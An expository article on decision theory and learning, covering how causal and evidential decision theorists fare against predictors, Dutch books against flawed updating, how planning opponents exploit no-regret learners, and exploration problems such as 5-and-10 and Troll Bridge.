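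The buyer loses money on average, but he is sometimes lucky. The seller could make the loss certain by letting him return the box for a small fee, but a buyer who foresaw this might not buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead add an earlier offer. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20.

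A CDT buyer knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday. Because he is not choosing a box yet, he evaluates the purchase as an outside observer would and expects to lose $0.25. He therefore pays the $0.20 to avoid it. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers, but he cannot bind himself on Monday to refuse on Tuesday. An agent that used EDT on Monday and expected to use CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

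If the agent has to learn how accurate the seller is, the theories can agree at first. Buying loses money on average only if the seller is right more than two-thirds of the time. Suppose an EDT agent starts as if it had already seen one correct prediction and one mistake, so it estimates her accuracy at 1/2. At that estimate, buying gains $0.50 on average, so EDT recommends it, as CDT does. Suppose the first box the agent buys is full and the next four are empty. Its estimate moves to 1/3, 1/2, 3/5, 2/3 and finally 5/7, and it stops buying, having lost $2. A CDT agent with the same record keeps buying and loses $0.25 per round on average for as long as the offers continue.

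### Replies on behalf of CDT

The seller can profit even if she predicts the buyer's choice only slightly better than chance, which matters because a causal decision theorist may deny that anyone could predict a CDT agent well enough. If she guesses which box the buyer will take with probability 0.55, she can put $2.10 in the other one. By the buyer's estimate, at least one box is still worth $1.05 or more and sells for $1, but the seller pays out only about $0.95 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program whose code the seller can read, she can predict it perfectly.

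Tossing a coin whose outcome the seller cannot predict would protect the buyer, but CDT never strictly prefers to do so. If one box always contains an extra cent, the buyer may prefer that box and reject the coin. Requiring a ratifiable choice does better, because the only acceptable option is then to toss a fair coin, which makes money on average. But the seller can respond with a policy of leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss, and under that policy no option is ratifiable.

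Careful deliberation defeats some similar schemes. Schwarz discusses one by Arif Ahmed in which an agent may press a button. Pressing costs $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw it and pays $1 otherwise. The agent can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. Since the agent trusts the predictor, it will take the bet, so pressing guarantees a $0.50 loss. If the agent starts out 70% confident that the predictor foresaw pressing, pressing looks better than not pressing, because the expected loss, including the bet, is $0.50 rather than $0.90.

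Under the best-equilibrium version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, the agent doesn't press the button and wins $0.50. An agent that has to act before it finishes reflecting would still press it. Even unlimited reflection doesn't help in the Adversarial Offer, because some box always looks worth buying, so the agent can settle only into indecision between the two.

Another response is to let the theory's advice change over time. In Newcomb's problem, CDT already recommends committing to one box before the predictor makes the forecast and taking both boxes afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the agent in Newcomb's problem loses its causal influence over the box between those times, while nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer could save the $0.20 by following on Tuesday the policy he would have chosen on Monday, but he would still lose money when the seller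 makes the Adversarial Offer by itself.

Borchert (2023) questions the probabilities that the argument attributes to the buyer. Evidence can support a precise conditional probability, such as a 25% chance that a box is full given that the buyer takes it, without supporting any precise unconditional probability that it is full. If so, CDT lacks the probability it needs and recommends nothing. The agent then needs a further rule, such as judging each option by the least favourable probability that the agent considers reasonable. Such a rule can recommend declining both boxes in the buyer's case and still recommend taking both in Newcomb's problem. Borchert acknowledges that the rule can also lead an agent to refuse useful information.

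This reply seems most convincing early on. Suppose an agent has bought a box thousands of times, choosing each side half the time, and has always seen what both boxes contained. If the seller errs equally often on each side and never predicts that the agent will decline, each box has been full about half the time. The record appears to support a precise probability of 1/2, which is enough for CDT to recommend buying, even though the same record shows an average loss of $0.25 per purchase.

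A more recent defence, Solomon's (2025) *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, appeals to risk aversion. It discusses the Frustrater, a problem by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells in which an agent can take one of two boxes or an envelope containing $40. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to take one box, the other contains $100. If it expected the agent to take the envelope, each box contains $50. Because the boxes always contain $100 between them, at least one always looks worth $50 or more. Standard CDT therefore never recommends the envelope, even though people who choose a box usually find it empty.

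Solomon uses Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which starts from an option's worst outcome and gives reduced weight to the chance of doing better. For example, the weight may be the square of the probability, so a 50% chance counts as 25%. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected the envelope and a 25% chance for each box, each box is worth only $31.25, and the agent takes the envelope. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and the agent's forecast of its own choice is allowed to settle, the agent ends up about 85% confident of taking the envelope.

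The same method does much less for a buyer facing the Adversarial Offer. With squared probabilities, a box that is full with probability p is worth 3p² − 1 dollars, so declining looks better only if p is below about 0.58 for both boxes. But a buyer who becomes confident of declining must also think the seller probably predicted this and filled both boxes, which makes buying attractive again. If the seller's errors are split evenly between the other two options, the buyer settles at only about 5% confidence in declining. The seller could also raise the $3 to $3.90, and this buyer would then always buy, while the seller would still earn 2.5 cents per sale on average. A buyer with a stronger aversion to risk would be harder to persuade.

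Other recent work suggests it is hard to keep CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem while rejecting its advice in problems like these. *Newcomb, Frustrated*, by Borchert and Spencer, combines Newcomb's problem with the Frustrater to show how hard it is to defend both taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and taking the envelope in the Frustrater. *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* (Fusco 2025) argues that when CDT is stated in terms of counterfactuals, an agent's probabilities for those counterfactuals collapse into evidential ones once the agent updates on its own act. If so, that version of CDT may leave a bookmaker no disagreement to exploit, but only because it loses what separates it from EDT.

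### Is EDT any safer?

EDT avoids the Adversarial Offer but is still vulnerable to a Dutch book that Vincent Conitzer constructs in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017). In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a sleeper once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and make her forget each waking. Her accepting a bet is evidence that she also accepts it on any other waking, and a bookmaker can exploit how EDT uses this evidence. Two people who share a bank account and cannot communicate can lose money in the same way without losing any memories, though Conitzer is less sure that their joint loss shows that either is irrational. The argument also does not seem to apply where a choice is evidence about something other than similar choices, so a restricted version of EDT might escape it.

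Demski argues that EDT is consistent over time when payoffs depend only on the actions an agent actually takes. An action then affects only the course of events in which the agent takes it, so the agent's earlier self has no reason to want a different choice. The argument covers the original Newcomb's problem but not XOR Blackmail, where whether the letter is sent depends on how the homeowner would respond.

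Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably earns less than CDT, and argues that for almost any two theories there are cases that favour each. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that no theory can earn the most in every problem, since a problem could reward agents for using a different theory. They object to CDT because its followers hand money to the seller when they could have kept what they had by buying nothing.

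## Can an opponent profit from the way an agent learns?

The Adversarial Offer takes money from agents that follow CDT. Other schemes don't depend on the agent following CDT, because they exploit how its beliefs or strategies change with experience. A bookmaker who can trade both before and after the evidence arrives can profit from any predictable departure from Bayesian updating. A bookmaker who can trade only afterwards can profit from overreaction but not from underreaction. In repeated games, an opponent can steer some learners into a pattern of play that lowers their payoffs, even though those learners have almost no regret.

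### Bets before and after the evidence

Conditionalization is the rule that after learning e, an agent's new probability for a claim should equal its old probability for that claim given e. David Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents that break this rule, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. The Dutch book is diachronic, meaning the bookmaker offers the bets at different times.

Suppose a barometer will either fall or rise overnight. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain if the barometer falls. But the agent would become 80% confident of rain on seeing it fall, and the bookmaker knows this. The bookmaker offers one bet in the evening, which is void if the barometer rises, and another in the morning only if it has fallen.

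| | Falls, then rain | Falls, then dry | Rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening bet against rain | −$0.40 | +$0.60 | $0 |
| Morning bet on rain | +$0.20 | −$0.80 | Not offered |
| Total | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | $0 |

Each bet is fair by the agent's probabilities when the agent accepts it. If the agent thinks the barometer is equally likely to rise or fall, the bookmaker can add an even bet of $0.10 that it will fall, and the agent then loses $0.10 whatever happens. If the agent's probability would instead move only to 50%, the bookmaker reverses the first two bets and profits from the underreaction.

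The scheme works only if the bookmaker can predict the agent's response. Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that an agent that picks its new probabilities at random is not open to this kind of Dutch book, though picking them at random does not make its beliefs reasonable.

Gallow shows that the argument also requires the things the agent might learn to form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true. A falling and a rising barometer meet this condition. But suppose a hidden object is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and the agent gives each a probability of 1/3. It will learn either just that the object is green or just that it is a sphere. Both are true of a green sphere, so the two possible pieces of evidence overlap.

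If the agent conditionalizes, its probability for a green sphere rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever it learns. The bookmaker can therefore get it to make two bets. Beforehand, the agent bets against a green sphere and stands to win $1/3 or lose $2/3. Afterwards, it bets on a green sphere and stands to win or lose $1/2. It loses $1/6 in total whether or not the sphere is green, this time because it conditionalizes.

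An agent avoids this Dutch book if it can learn what it was told and takes that into account, because its evidence then forms a partition. If a fair coin determines what it learns about a green sphere, then "I was told that it is green" leaves the probability of a green sphere at 1/3. Gallow's case applies only to an agent that cannot learn what it was told, for instance because its beliefs describe the object but not its own evidence. Lewis thought that an ideally rational agent would never be in this position, but Timothy Williamson argues that inexact perception can produce overlapping evidence.

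Gallow concludes that if we condemn every agent open to a diachronic Dutch book, we must accept that the right response to evidence depends on what else the agent might have learned, as well as on the evidence and the agent's earlier probabilities.

Bas van Fraassen used a similar Dutch book to argue that agents should trust their future beliefs. Under his principle of Reflection, if an agent supposes that it will later be 80% confident of rain, its probability for rain on that supposition should be 80%. This would be poor advice for an agent that expects to misread its evidence. Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* argues that van Fraassen's bookmaker needs infallible knowledge of the agent's later probabilities, since a mistake about them could leave the agent with a profit. The Dutch book for conditionalization doesn't require that knowledge, so an agent can update by conditionalization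 without trusting its later self.

An agent can also conditionalize faithfully while being wrong about how likely each piece of evidence is in each state of the world. This will often happen while the agent is still estimating those likelihoods. Catonini and Lanzani, in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, prove that such an agent can avoid a sure loss but not a loss on average, provided it doesn't treat impossible evidence as possible.

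In one example, Larry takes the first bus that comes to one of three places where there might be fireworks. If he finds none, he thinks they are probably where the previous bus went. At the marina, he thinks they are probably at the square, so he accepts a bet that pays 9 if they are there and costs 10 if they are at the park. He would accept similar bets at the other two places. Wherever the fireworks are, he is equally likely to end up at either of the wrong places. He wins 9 at one and loses 10 at the other, so he loses on average.

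### Overreaction and underreaction

Lewis's bookmaker can trade at both times and sees the evidence himself. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) models a weaker opponent. The agent and the opponent start with the same probabilities for the possible states of the world. The agent then sees a signal that the opponent does not. Before anyone learns the true state, the opponent offers a menu of actions whose payoffs depend on the state. The agent picks one or declines them all for a payoff of zero. The opponent knows how accurate the signal is and how the agent responds to it.

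An agent overreacts if its belief moves further than Bayes' theorem implies, and underreacts if it moves less. In one standard model with two states and even starting odds, the agent raises the correct odds to a power β. It overreacts if β is above 1 and underreacts if β is below 1. With β = 2, it counts each piece of evidence twice, as a person might if they didn't realise that two news reports came from the same source.

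Suppose a used car is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and a mechanic's private report to the buyer is right 70% of the time. After a favourable report, the buyer should be 70% confident that the car is sound, but with β = 2 the buyer is 84% confident. The seller offers a deal that gains the buyer $1,000 if the car is sound and loses $4,000 if it is faulty. After a favourable report, the buyer accepts, expecting to gain about $220, but the deal's expected value is 0.7 × $1,000 − 0.3 × $4,000 = −$500. After an unfavourable report, the buyer declines. Since half of the reports are favourable, the buyer loses an average of $250 per offer. The seller can increase this loss without limit by scaling up both the gain and the loss in the deal, provided the buyer can pay.

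A buyer with β = 1/2 is only 60% confident that the car is sound after a favourable report, and still 40% confident after an unfavourable one, when 30% would be correct. Suppose the seller offers a deal that gains the buyer $1,300 if the car is sound and loses him $700 if it is faulty. The buyer accepts after an unfavourable report and loses $100 on average, but he also accepts after a favourable report and gains $700 on average. The seller can't see the report, so he can't offer the deal only when it hurts the buyer. Overall, the buyer gains $300 on average.

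Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that no menu of deals, however long, can give an underreacting agent a negative expected payoff. An underreacting agent's belief lies between its starting belief and the correct one. If it wrongly accepts a deal after one signal, the deal must already have looked good before any signal arrived, so it is profitable on average across all the signals. They also prove that when there are only two possible signals, only underreaction (including exact Bayesian updating) guarantees this protection.

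The result covers losses but not missed opportunities. If the deal gained $1,000 or lost $2,000, it would be worth $100 on average after a favourable report, but the cautious buyer would turn it down. Underreaction also does not help against Lewis's bookmaker, who can trade both before and after the signal.

The protection also depends on the starting belief. Suppose the buyer updates correctly but starts out 60% confident that the car is sound, when 50% is right. A favourable report raises this to 78%, above the correct 70%. The buyer then accepts a deal that gains $1,000 if the car is sound and loses $3,000 if it isn't, which has an expected value of −$200. As von Beringe and Whitmeyer note, with two states and two signals, a wrong starting belief always produces an overreaction to one of the signals. An agent early in its learning period may therefore overreact even if it updates correctly.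 Moving its beliefs less than it calculates it should would leave a margin for such errors, but the agent would miss some good deals.

### Leading a learner into a bad habit

In a repeated game, an opponent can also influence what the agent learns. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a game of T rounds between a learner and an optimizer, an opponent that plans ahead. The paper compares the optimizer's earnings with its Stackelberg value, the most the optimizer could earn per round, on average, by announcing a fixed set of probabilities for its actions and letting the learner choose its best reply.

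If the learner's regret per round goes to zero, the optimizer can earn at least about its Stackelberg value per round by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round, because the learner will discover the best reply. Deng and colleagues assume that none of the learner's actions is redundant. In the long run, the optimizer can sometimes earn more than this if the learner has three actions, but not if the learner has only two or if one player's gain is always the other's loss.

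The learners at risk are mean-based, meaning they rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of another. Hedge is one of them. In this example from Deng and colleagues, the optimizer picks the row and the learner picks the column. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second. The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
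| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants the learner to play Right against Bottom. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average whatever the learner does. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the optimizer plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. The table shows what each of the learner's actions would have earned in total if the learner had played it from the start.

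| After round | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that always takes the action with the best record plays Left for about 550 rounds and then Right for about 450. Mid is the best reply to Bottom, but its poor record from the first half keeps the learner from choosing it before the game ends. The optimizer earns about 900 units, or 0.9 per round. Hedge shifts more gradually, but with its learning rate set for this game, the optimizer would still earn about 570 units on average.

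More experience doesn't remove this weakness, since in a game ten times as long the optimizer would wait ten times as long before switching. The optimizer does need to know roughly when the game will end. If it kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, it would start to lose 2 units per round as the learner moved to Mid. If it went back to Top, it would also lose 2 units per round for the 4,500 rounds that Left would need to catch up.

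The optimizer does not need to know which mean-based algorithm the learner uses, because the same plan works against all of them. Finding the best plan is harder. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* left this as an open problem, and *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) examines whether an efficient algorithm exists.

### Swap regret

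The learner that picks the action with the best record earns a total of 0 in this game. No single action played in every round would have earned more, so its regret is zero, even though it played Right for 450 rounds in which Mid would have earned 1 more each time.

Swap regret detects this mistake. It is the most the learner could have gained by replacing each of its actions with a fixed alternative, which may be different for each action. Here the best change is to keep Left and replace every Right with Mid, so the swap regret is 450. Theorists say a learner has no swap regret if its expected swap regret per round goes to zero against every opponent.

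Deng and colleagues prove that against a no-swap-regret learner, the optimizer cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value per round in the long run. Because the learner has almost no swap regret, any action it plays in a substantial share of the rounds must be nearly the best reply to the optimizer's average behaviour in those rounds. The optimizer could have committed to that average behaviour from the start, so it earns little more than its Stackelberg value in those rounds.

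In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) explains how such a learner escapes the trap. The learner keeps a separate record for each action, covering only the rounds in which it played that action. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record, in which Mid soon looks better because the losses from the first half don't count. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to convert any ordinary no-regret algorithm into one with this property.

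The protection can be slow to take effect. In one of Hartline's examples, the learner chooses between Left and Right. If the optimizer plays Up, Left gives the optimizer 1 and the learner 0, while Right gives the optimizer 0 and the learner a small amount ε. If the optimizer plays Down, both get 0. The optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0, but a learner with swap regret r per round may play Left in a fraction r/ε of the rounds, giving the optimizer r/ε per round.

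Suppose ε is 0.01 and the learner's swap regret per round is 1/√T. After 10,000 rounds, the optimizer could still have earned 1 unit in every round, the most the game allows. After a million rounds, it could still have averaged 0.1 units per round. The learner loses at most 0.01 per round, so an opponent can profit a lot even when the learner loses little.

### The price of resisting manipulation

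A learner can also earn less by resisting manipulation. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) cites work on contracts in which both sides earn more when the learner uses a manipulable algorithm.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues consider a learner that knows its own payoffs but not the optimizer's, and ask which algorithms it could replace without risk. One algorithm dominates another if it does at least as well in the long run against every optimizer and substantially better against some. They prove that an algorithm with no swap regret is never dominated, whereas Hedge is dominated in some games. Many other algorithms are also undominated, so this doesn't establish a single best choice. They also show that all algorithms with no swap regret offer the optimizer the same set of long-run outcomes. Against a planning opponent, the choice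 among them therefore matters only for how they behave before they approach those outcomes.

A learner needs a different kind of protection in a Bayesian game, where it sees some private information before each move and its strategy must specify an action for everything it might see. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) explains that the optimizer can still secure its Stackelberg value against a low-regret learner. But Hartline notes that low swap regret, in the ordinary sense, no longer prevents the optimizer from earning more.

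*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) uses a measure called profile swap regret for a broad class of such games. If a learner's profile swap regret per round goes to zero, no opponent can manipulate the learner. If it doesn't, the learner would have done better against some optimizer by using an algorithm for which it does. According to *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026), minimising full swap regret is intractable in these richer games, but efficient algorithms exist for profile swap regret.

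Several learners facing one optimizer are harder to protect. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, give the example of sellers whose pricing algorithms all face the same marketplace owner. Even if each seller has no swap regret, the owner may gain by varying its strategy over time. The sellers randomise separately in each round, but their strategies can still shift together from one round to the next. (The optimizer's own guarantee can fail too. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game with two no-regret learners in which it earns less than its Stackelberg value.)

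Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the sellers jointly if all of them use the algorithms. In every round, however, the algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no seller could gain by changing only its own strategy. No known algorithm does this quickly in all games. Collina and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable, because any fast algorithm that protected the sellers jointly and kept regret low could be used to find Nash equilibria quickly.

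Budgets create a further problem, because the learner must choose between spending now and saving for a better opportunity that may never come. No learner with a budget can guarantee low regret against every opponent. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, therefore set two goals. The opponent should earn no more than it could by committing in advance to a plan with at most two phases, and the learner should have low regret whenever the opponent's strategy stays fixed for a long stretch.

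Without budgets, low swap regret ensures both low regret and resistance to manipulation. With budgets, a learner can be impossible to manipulate and still have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, against an opponent that never changes its strategy. This can happen if different mistaken forecasts all lead the learner to the same cautious action. The forecasts' errors cancel out, and the learner never discovers a better action that would keep it within budget on average.

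The algorithm that Fikioris and colleagues propose achieves both goals by making random forecasts of each action's reward and cost, then choosing the best reply within its budget. The forecasts must be random because an optimizer that can simulate a deterministic learner wins every round of matching pennies, but would win only half by committing to a strategy. For budgeted auctions, Fikioris and colleagues had earlier found that a deterministic one-line rule is enough, under a mild assumption about how much the bidders value the items. The rule raises bids after underspending and lowers them after overspending. With this rule, however, the limit on the optimizer's extra earnings grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

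Even the √T limit may barely restrict the optimizer in early rounds. It includes a factor that grows as the number of actions rises and the learner's budget shrinks. Suppose each player has three actions, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the learner can spend 0.1 per round. If the unspecified constant in the formula were 1, the limit on the optimizer's extra earnings would be about 0.78 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.02 after a million.

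## Why can an early false belief last, and does exploring cure it?

In the game against a planning opponent, the learner avoided Mid because of losses from an earlier phase of play. Even without an opponent, a false belief can keep a learner from taking the action that would provide evidence to correct it. The usual cure is exploration, which means taking an action that currently looks worse to learn its result. Exploration works in simple problems, but the learner can draw the wrong conclusion from it when the environment responds to predictions of the learner's actions.

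### The 5-and-10 problem

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives the simplest example. In every round, an agent chooses either 5, which gives it a utility of 0.5, or 10, which gives it a utility of 1. It uses a logical inductor's prices to estimate its utility given each choice, and it takes 10 unless the estimate for 5 is higher. The agent should learn to take 10, but Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors, it ends up always taking 5.

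Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. In each round, it sells, for almost nothing, contracts that pay the agent's utility if the agent takes 10. If the agent takes 5, the contracts are void and the buyers get their money back. The other traders can't afford to push the price up, so the agent's estimate for 10 stays near 0. The wealthy trader also keeps the estimate for 5 near its correct value of 0.5. So the agent takes 5, the contracts on 10 are void, and the trader loses nothing and can repeat this in the next round.

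The logical induction criterion allows this because a trader who knows that 10 is worth 1 can't profit from that knowledge, as its own contracts on 10 are void too. Waiting for the learning period to end wouldn't help, since the estimate for 10 is close to its long-run value from the start. The agent's beliefs have settled, but its estimate for 10, the action it doesn't take, is wrong by a full unit.

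The example shows only that such an inductor exists. In a comment on the post, Sam Eisenstat says the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so theorists often have to consider the worst case, such as a hostile trader with enough money. He expects the problems they find this way to correspond to real ones, but calls this a difficult question.

Bayesian agents can also get stuck. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) mentions a result by Leike and Hutter about AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent with unlimited computing power. If its starting beliefs give high probability to a world where any departure from a certain sequence of actions leads to hell, the agent keeps to that sequence.

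Eisenstat also suggests a way to solve the 5-and-10 problem without exploring, which is to require the inductor's prices to obey the logic of "and", "or" and "not" and to give probability 1 to everything already proved. It is a theorem that if the agent takes 10, its utility is 1, so "the agent takes 10 and gets 1" would have the same price as "the agent takes 10". Whenever that price was above zero, the estimated utility of taking 10 would be exactly 1, no matter how much money the trader had.

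However, the 5-and-10 problem is meant to illustrate a more general difficulty. Eisenstat says the real interest is in problems where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to, at least with its computing power, and must generalise from experience. A doctor, for example, can't use logical consistency to work out what an untried drug will do.

### Exploring at a fixed rate

Boundedly rational inductive agents avoid this trap because of the coverage condition. If they kept rejecting a hypothesis that recommends 10 and promises 1, the condition would make them keep testing it. The logical induction criterion doesn't require tests, so Garrabrant adds them to the agent's decision rule. If the agent's probability of taking some action falls below a small number ε, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher estimate, as before.

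Suppose ε is 0.01. If the price of "the agent takes 10" were below 0.01, the agent would take 10, and anyone who bought a share at that price would profit, so traders push the price up to about 0.01. The price stays close to the threshold, as it does for the sentence about its own price, and the agent takes 10 in about 1% of rounds, at times its inductor can't predict.

The wealthy trader now has to pay out on its contracts in those rounds. If it has $100 and must risk $1 in every round to hold the estimate down, it will run out of money after about 10,000 rounds. By then, the agent has taken 5 about 9,900 times and lost about 4,950 units compared with always taking 10. In the long run, it takes 10 in at least 99% of rounds, but it may still lose up to 5 units per 1,000 rounds by exploring. In other problems, one exploratory act could do permanent harm.

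A reader of the post asked whether the agent had to take the action, or whether it might be enough to give money to traders who bet that each action was possible. The agent would then always start out thinking it might take 10. Eisenstat replied that this would cost the wealthy trader nothing. Its contracts lose money only if the agent takes 10, whatever probability the market gives that action.

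### Exploring less and less often

An agent can explore less often over time so that it doesn't keep losing reward to exploration at the same rate. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which presents an idea of Garrabrant's, sets two requirements. The expected number of explorations must grow without bound, so that a trader who keeps betting against a good action eventually runs out of money. The probability of exploring must also approach zero, so that the share of rounds spent exploring does too.

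The table gives the expected number of explorations for three schedules, where n is the number of the round.

| Probability of exploring in round n | First 1,000 rounds | First 1,000,000 rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 10,000 | No limit |
| 1/n | about 7.5 | about 14.4 | No limit |
| 2^(−n) | about 1 | about 1 | 1 |

Only 1/n meets both requirements. With 2^(−n), the agent explores about once in total, and a trader who can afford a few losses may be able to keep the estimate low forever. If the agent decided by independent coin tosses, it would have a 29% chance of never exploring.

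But 1/n meets the requirements very slowly. If the trader with $100 again loses $1 per exploration, it takes about 1.5 × 10^43 rounds for the expected number of explorations to reach 100. The agent learns to take 10 in the limit, but this guarantee doesn't help an agent with a realistic lifetime.

Rare exploration also makes estimates less reliable. As *Musings on Exploration* explains, we calculate an expectation given an action by dividing by the probability of that action, so small errors are magnified when the action is rare. Suppose an agent overestimates the chance of "I take 10 and it goes well" by 0.001. Its estimate of how likely 10 is to go well is off by 0.002 if it takes 10 with probability 0.5, but by 0.1 if it takes 10 with probability 0.01.

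Exploring with probability 1/n in round n has another problem if some rounds matter more than others. Suppose the important decisions come in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of explorations in those rounds is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which adds up to 1. A trader could bet against the good action only in those rounds and risk very little. Any simple schedule that falls to zero has this weakness, because one can always pick rounds far enough apart to keep the expected number of explorations small.

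*Density Zero Exploration* solves this by listing all the sets of rounds that a program can efficiently identify and giving each set X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. X adds p(X)/k to the probability of exploring in round n if n is the kth member of X, and nothing if n isn't in X. The expected number of explorations within X is therefore at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which grows without limit.

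For example, suppose the set of all rounds has weight 1/2 and the powers of 2 have weight 1/4. Round 1,024 is the tenth power of 2, counting from 2, so these two sets contribute (1/2)(1/1,024) + (1/4)(1/10), or about 0.0255, to the probability of exploring in that round. Under the plain 1/n schedule, that probability is only about 0.001. The overall probability still falls to zero. However, exploration may take a long time to occur on a set late in the list. If the set's weight is 0.1, its own contribution doesn't add up to one expected exploration until its 12,367th member.

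### Does the agent really keep exploring?

Instead of exploring at random, an agent that uses a logical inductor can explore by a calculation whose result the inductor can't predict. The probability of exploring is then a market price, so we need an argument that the agent actually explores infinitely often. The natural argument is by contradiction. If the agent stopped exploring in some set of rounds, a trader could sell shares in "the agent will explore in this round", collecting about 1/k dollars in the kth round of the set. The shares would never pay out, so the trader's income would have no upper limit, which is impossible in a logical inductor's market.

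*A Difficulty With Density Zero Exploration* (2018) shows that this argument can fail if the trader learns the results late. Until the trader learns that the agent didn't explore, it may owe $1 on each share it sold. Suppose it sells a share for 1/n dollars in round n but learns the result only in round 2n. If it sells in every round, its possible debts grow without limit. If it waits for each result before selling again, it can sell only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and earns at most $2 in total.

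An update to the post says that this isn't really an issue, given a suitable assumption about how long the results take to arrive. We can see why in the example. The powers of 2 are themselves a set that a program can efficiently identify, so the rule in *Density Zero Exploration* gives them their own series with no limit. The trader can sell only in those rounds, learn each result before the next sale, and still make an unlimited profit if the agent stops exploring. Even before the update, the post stated a strong expectation that the agent would explore infinitely often, and the problem it raised was that the obvious proof failed.

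### When exploration teaches the wrong lesson

More exploration doesn't help if the results are misleading. Garrabrant describes a second game, in which the agent's utility is

(A + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1,000

Here A is the number the agent takes, and P(A = 5) is the probability the agent's own inductor assigns to its taking 5. The agent gets slightly more for taking 10, but much more if P(A = 5) is high. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has exactly the same beliefs as the agent.

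Suppose again that the agent explores in 1% of rounds. The predictor can't foresee which rounds these are, so its forecast depends only on what the agent usually does.

| The agent's habit | Utility when it takes 5 | Utility when it takes 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 5 in 99% of rounds | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| Takes 10 in 99% of rounds | 0.006 | 0.011 |

If the agent usually takes 5, it finds by experimenting that 10 yields 0.005 more utility, so it switches to 10. As the forecast adjusts, its utility drops from about 0.104 to about 0.011 per round. When it then experiments with 5, it gets only 0.006, which seems to confirm that it was right to switch. Both estimates are accurate, so the results can't be used to correct them, but they don't measure how much utility the agent would get if it usually took 5.

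A causal decision theorist could say this lesson is correct, because taking 10 adds 0.005 whatever the forecast. Exploration correctly measures the effect of a single act, as a randomised trial does. But the agent makes the same choice in every round, and this habit has an effect about 20 times as large in the opposite direction.

In another of Garrabrant's examples, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate it. We can use the earlier payoffs (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player). If both cooperate in 99% of rounds and neither can predict when the other will explore, cooperating earns the agent 1.98 on average and its random defections earn 2.98. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect this and defects too. Defecting then earns 1.02 and cooperating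 earns 0.02, so the agent has no reason to return to cooperating.

The identical agents that Meulemans and colleagues studied could learn to cooperate because they always acted alike. Here, random exploration removes the correlation that made cooperation worthwhile. Garrabrant traces the problem to the agent taking an action either because it looks best or because the exploration rule requires it. Other agents may be able to predict the action in only one of these cases. Exploring less often doesn't change this, since the remaining experiments are still surprises.

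### Troll Bridge

In Troll Bridge, the outcome depends directly on why the agent acts. The agent gets a utility of 0.5 for staying on its side of a river and 1 for crossing a bridge safely. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring, which leaves the agent with 0, but not if it crosses because crossing looks best.

This can trap even a simple learner that doesn't reason about proofs. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 0.4 for crossing. It stays put except when it explores, and every exploratory crossing ends in an explosion, so its estimate falls further. If it had started at 0.6, it would have crossed, received 1 and kept crossing. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers this unfortunate but less severe than the main problem, because it requires both a low starting estimate and an environment that punishes exploration.

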